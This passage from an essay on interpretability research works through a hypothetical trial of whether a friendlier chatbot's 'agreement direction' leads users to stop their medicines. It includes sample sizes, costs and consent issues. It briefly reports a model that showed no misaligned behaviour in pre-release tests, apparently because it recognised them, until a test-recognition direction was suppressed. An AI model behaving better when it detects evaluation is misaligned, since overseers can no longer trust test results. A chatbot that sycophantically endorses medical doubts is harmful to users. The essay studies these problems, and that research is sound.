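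The participants also pointed to cheaper sources of early warning. An analysis of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum found that discussions of attachment and emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. Researchers can use such posts to decide which outcomes to measure, though not to establish what caused the dependence. The participants also wanted studies to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. A trial that enrols only users will miss any effect on non-users.

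A gradual release can reveal that a new version harms people, but not why. Without knowing the reason, the developer can withdraw the version but may release the same fault again later. Researchers who have found a suspicious mechanism don't know whether it affects anyone. One study could address both problems if researchers used the mechanism to choose in advance whom to follow.

### A linked study, step by step

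Suppose a company is about to replace its chatbot with a friendlier version. Its researchers compare the two and find a direction in the model's internal activity that promotes agreement. When a user sounds certain about a medical decision, this direction is more active in the new version than in the old one. In laboratory tests, turning the direction down makes the new version question such users as often as the old one did, without changing its other answers.

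The researchers then turn it into a forecast about people. Some users, say 5%, have told the chatbot that they doubt a medicine they take. The researchers predict that the update will make these users, but not other users, more likely to stop taking the medicine within three months without asking a doctor. They have to specify the group, the outcome, the size of the change and the period, because "some vulnerable users may suffer" would fit almost any result. They should also choose the group from conversations from before the update, because a friendlier chatbot might lead more people to mention their medicines, and then the two groups would no longer be comparable.

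Another team makes a competing forecast without looking inside the model. It can read answers from both versions, study patterns of use and talk to psychiatrists. It also has to pick 5% of users, and might pick those who chat most after midnight. This applies Orgad and colleagues' rule of comparison to people.

Both teams register their forecasts with an outside body before anyone receives the update. Otherwise, someone could search the results afterwards for a group that did worse. Among 100 groups with no real effect, about five would pass the usual statistical test by chance.

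Next, the company randomly assigns users to the old version, the new version, or the new version with the agreement direction turned down. If more people stop their medicines with the new version than with the old one, and turning the direction down brings the rate back to its old level, the direction is a cause of the harm. Without the third group, the study could show that the update harmed the people the company had predicted from the mechanism, but something else in the update might have been responsible.

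The conversations don't show whether people kept taking their medicine, so the researchers ask for permission to check pharmacy records. They ask before assigning the versions, so that the update can't influence who agrees. Unlike a survey inside the app, the records also cover people who stop using the chatbot, perhaps because it harmed them. Someone may not pick up a prescription because a doctor advised against it, so an assessor who doesn't know which version the person had should check each case.

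An independent board monitors the results and can stop the trial. If the laboratory evidence already makes serious harm likely, the company shouldn't release the new version to anyone. It could instead test the mechanism in a chatbot people already use, by turning the direction down for a random group of users and checking whether they are less likely than other users to stop taking their medicines.

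Finally, the researchers compare the forecasts. They look most closely at the people whom only one team picked, since both forecasts do equally well or badly on the rest. If the extra cases are mostly among people whom only the first team picked, looking inside the model provided information that the other team didn't get from outputs and usage. If the night-time users fared just as badly, the company could have made an equally good forecast at much lower cost.

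### How many people it takes

Suppose that 0.10% of all users stop a medicine in this way with the old version and 0.12% with the new one. (These rates are invented.) Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed for each version is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

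The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With rates of 0.10% and 0.12%, n is about 431,000 per group, and the researchers would expect 431 cases with the old version and 517 with the new one.

The early stages of a gradual release would be far too small for this. With 10,000 people per version, researchers could reliably detect only a rise from 0.10% to about 0.27%. With 100,000, they could detect a rise to about 0.14%.

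Now suppose the mechanism correctly places all the cases, with either version, in 5% of users. The rates in this group are then 20 times as high, at 2.0% and 2.4%, and the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0234) / 0.004² ≈ 21,100

people per version. A trial of two versions would have to follow 42,200 people instead of 862,000. (The modified version would add another 21,100.)

The targeted trial needs far fewer volunteers, but to find 21,100 people who belong to a group that makes up 5% of users, the company must search the conversations of 422,000. That is easy for a company with a billion users, and much easier than persuading 862,000 people to share their medical records.

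People who never mention their medicines to a chatbot also stop taking them. If these ordinary cases are equally common among all users, and the update causes extra cases only in the 5%, the rate in that group rises from 0.10% to 0.50%. About 2,900 people per version would then be enough, because fewer ordinary cases would obscure the extra ones.

All these numbers hold only if people keep using the version they were given. If a quarter of them switch to another company's chatbot, the difference between the groups shrinks by about a quarter and the trial needs about 1.8 times as many people.

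### When the mechanism is wrong

The table shows what happens to a trial with 21,100 people per version if the 5% group contains fewer of the cases than the researchers expected.

| Share of all cases in the 5% group | Rates in the group, old and new version | People needed per version | Chance of detecting the harm with 21,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0% and 2.4% | 21,100 | 80% |
| Half | 1.0% and 1.2% | 42,700 | 50% |
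| 5%, as in any random group | 0.10% and 0.12% | 431,000 | 9% |

If the mechanism has nothing to do with the harm, the researchers can expect about 21 cases with the old version and 25 with the new one, and will probably find no significant difference. The company might then conclude that the update is safe and release it to everyone. Among 1.2 billion users, a rise of 0.02 percentage points would mean another 240,000 people stopping a medicine without advice.

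The researchers can catch some of these mistakes before the release. If they believe that every case falls in the 5%, they can follow 3,000 other people who use the old version. If the cases occurred at the same rate everywhere, they would expect to find about three among these people, with only a 5% chance of finding none.

This check covers existing cases, but the update could harm different people. The trial should therefore also include a random sample of users outside the group. With 21,100 of them per version, the researchers could detect a rise from 0.10% to about 0.21%, so they would notice if the harm became twice as common, but not if it became a fifth more common. A null result in the targeted group would justify saying only that the update probably doesn't cause this harm in that group, not that the update is safe.

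Researchers can also investigate why a forecast failed. The direction may not have responded in real conversations as it did in the laboratory. Or the direction may have responded, and the chatbot agreed with people who then ignored it. The company can tell which happened by measuring the direction during conversations, if the participants have agreed to that.

### Access, privacy and consent

The company in this example has the model and the conversations and can assign versions, while pharmacies have the outcomes. Outside researchers usually have none of these. The participants in Singapore recommended secure systems that would let outsiders test a model without seeing its parameters, and without the company seeing which tests they ran. Engineers know how to build such systems in principle, but nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires.

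The list of people in the 5% group is sensitive because everyone on it has told a chatbot about doubts over a medicine. Software could compile it without any employee reading the conversations, much as Anthropic used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations. The company could then invite people on the list together with a random selection of other users, so that an invitation wouldn't reveal who was on the list. To keep the company from learning who had stopped a medicine, an outside body could hold the pharmacy records under code numbers. The company would send that body only each person's version and group, and no conversations.

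Consent is harder to arrange. People have a right to know about the risks of a trial, but anyone told that a chatbot may agree too readily about medicines will probably be more careful with it. Researchers could warn participants about the risk of bad medical advice beforehand and explain the suspected mechanism afterwards. An ethics committee would have to decide whether that is enough. People in an acute crisis may be unable to consent, and if they are the ones most at risk, leaving them out will make the trial underestimate the harm.

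Many others will refuse. If one in ten agrees, the company has to search the conversations of about 8.4 million users and invite 422,000 people from the group to get 42,200. Refusals don't bias the comparison, because the researchers ask before assigning versions. But the result applies to people willing to share their medical records with researchers, who may also be more likely to ask a doctor before stopping a medicine.

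### Who pays

At an invented price of £20 to follow one person, the targeted trial would cost £844,000 and the untargeted one £17.2 million. A company could then spend £16 million on finding the mechanism and still save money, provided the forecast was right. An interpretability team could make this case to an employer that cares only about cost. The case is weaker if the rival forecast captures half the harm, because a trial based on that forecast would cost only about £1.7 million.

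Universities are unlikely to pay for trials like this from their current grants. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge funding from Samsung, American government agencies and philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving. That money supports research on models, which doesn't require following tens of thousands of people.

The companies can afford the trial, but they may lose customers if the results are bad. The participants in Singapore noted that rivals can share much safety research without losing much of their competitive advantage, as aircraft manufacturers do. This is more plausible for research methods than for a finding that one company's chatbot leads people to stop taking their medicines. A company could reasonably pay for the trial if an outside body chose the researchers, held the registered forecasts and published the result whatever it was. Few companies would volunteer for this,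 so a regulator might have to require it.

### How much research should aim at a use

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim at practical results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a "proxy task", a test whose measurable result should reflect progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if these fail. Barez and colleagues contrast this approach with an "ambitious" one that still aims at a complete understanding of models.

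The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score meant. It learned far more once it tried the autoencoders on tasks.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives an example of the work it recommends. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Without this edit, Anthropic might have believed the 0%. The 8% still comes from artificial tests, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves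 with real users.

Proxy tasks have the same weakness as proxy labels. The American hospital software predicted cost well but still passed over sicker patients. Likewise, an interpretability team can succeed at its chosen task without changing anything for users. An occasional linked study would check whether success at the task is associated with any difference outside the laboratory.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), the computer scientist David Bau's reply to Nanda's team, recounts how the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made fine lenses for spectacles.

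In 1609 Galileo built a telescope and used it to show the Venetian Senate ships still far out at sea, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, because it is the first intelligence besides our own that people can take apart.

A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to settle a dispute about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and added this background to his text. The story therefore supports research that has a definite question but no application yet. It is also a success story, and people rarely tell stories about curious people who found nothing.

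Some interpretability findings have also become useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Their discovery helped engineers design better models of a different type. Google DeepMind also allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result with a proxy task at the end. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work too, so the dispute is mostly about how much of it to do.

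Bau's priority is closer to the study of effects than his title suggests. He thinks the most important interpretability research helps people keep understanding the world, as when chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero, and that there is too little of it. He asks whether AI will "make us all dumb". Acemoglu and colleagues raise the same worry in theory with their example of farmers. Researchers could test it by giving one group AI advice alone and another group the same advice with lessons drawn from the model, then measuring what each group knows a year later without the AI.

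### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine often lacks the knowledge to justify a decision fully, and that in such cases it can matter more to verify that a system is accurate than to explain its results. A full justification would require an expert to know the relevant causes in the body and the principles for acting on them. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works is still uncertain.

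Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, take a similar view of AI in general. They want experts to check systems' predictions against real outcomes and certify their performance, instead of producing explanations after the fact. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The pooled experiments with people give this only weak support, since explanations added very little to the advice itself.

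London is right that a tested treatment without an explanation is better than an explained treatment that nobody has tested. But his comparison with medicines sets a higher standard than accuracy. Doctors accepted aspirin because it relieved pain, which is an effect on patients. A diagnostic system that has only matched recorded diagnoses hasn't been shown to benefit patients. A less accurate system could do patients more good if doctors understood it well enough to use it properly.

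Testing alone also often misses rare harms because most trials are too small. Researchers who know the mechanism can work out whom to watch, as they did with the 5% of users in the example.

Outcomes that take years to appear are a greater problem for AI than for medicines. Aspirin remained the same molecule for a century, so doctors could keep learning about it. Developers may replace a chatbot within months, so a five-year trial could produce results about a product that no longer exists. If researchers can show that the successor contains the same mechanism and responds to users in the same way, the old results are still some evidence about the new product.

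A trial with British adults may not predict what happens to teenagers in Brazil, or to the same adults after the company rewrites the chatbot's instructions. An explanation of the chatbot might suggest which changes matter, as an explanation of Thompson's circuit would have done. Such an explanation can be wrong, so it is better used to choose which trials to repeat than as a reason to skip them. A company that updates its chatbot every month can't finish a three-month trial of each version before releasing the next. It could measure how the agreement direction responds in every version and repeat the trial when that response changes. It could also repeat the trial at regular intervals, in case a new version causes the same harm in another way.
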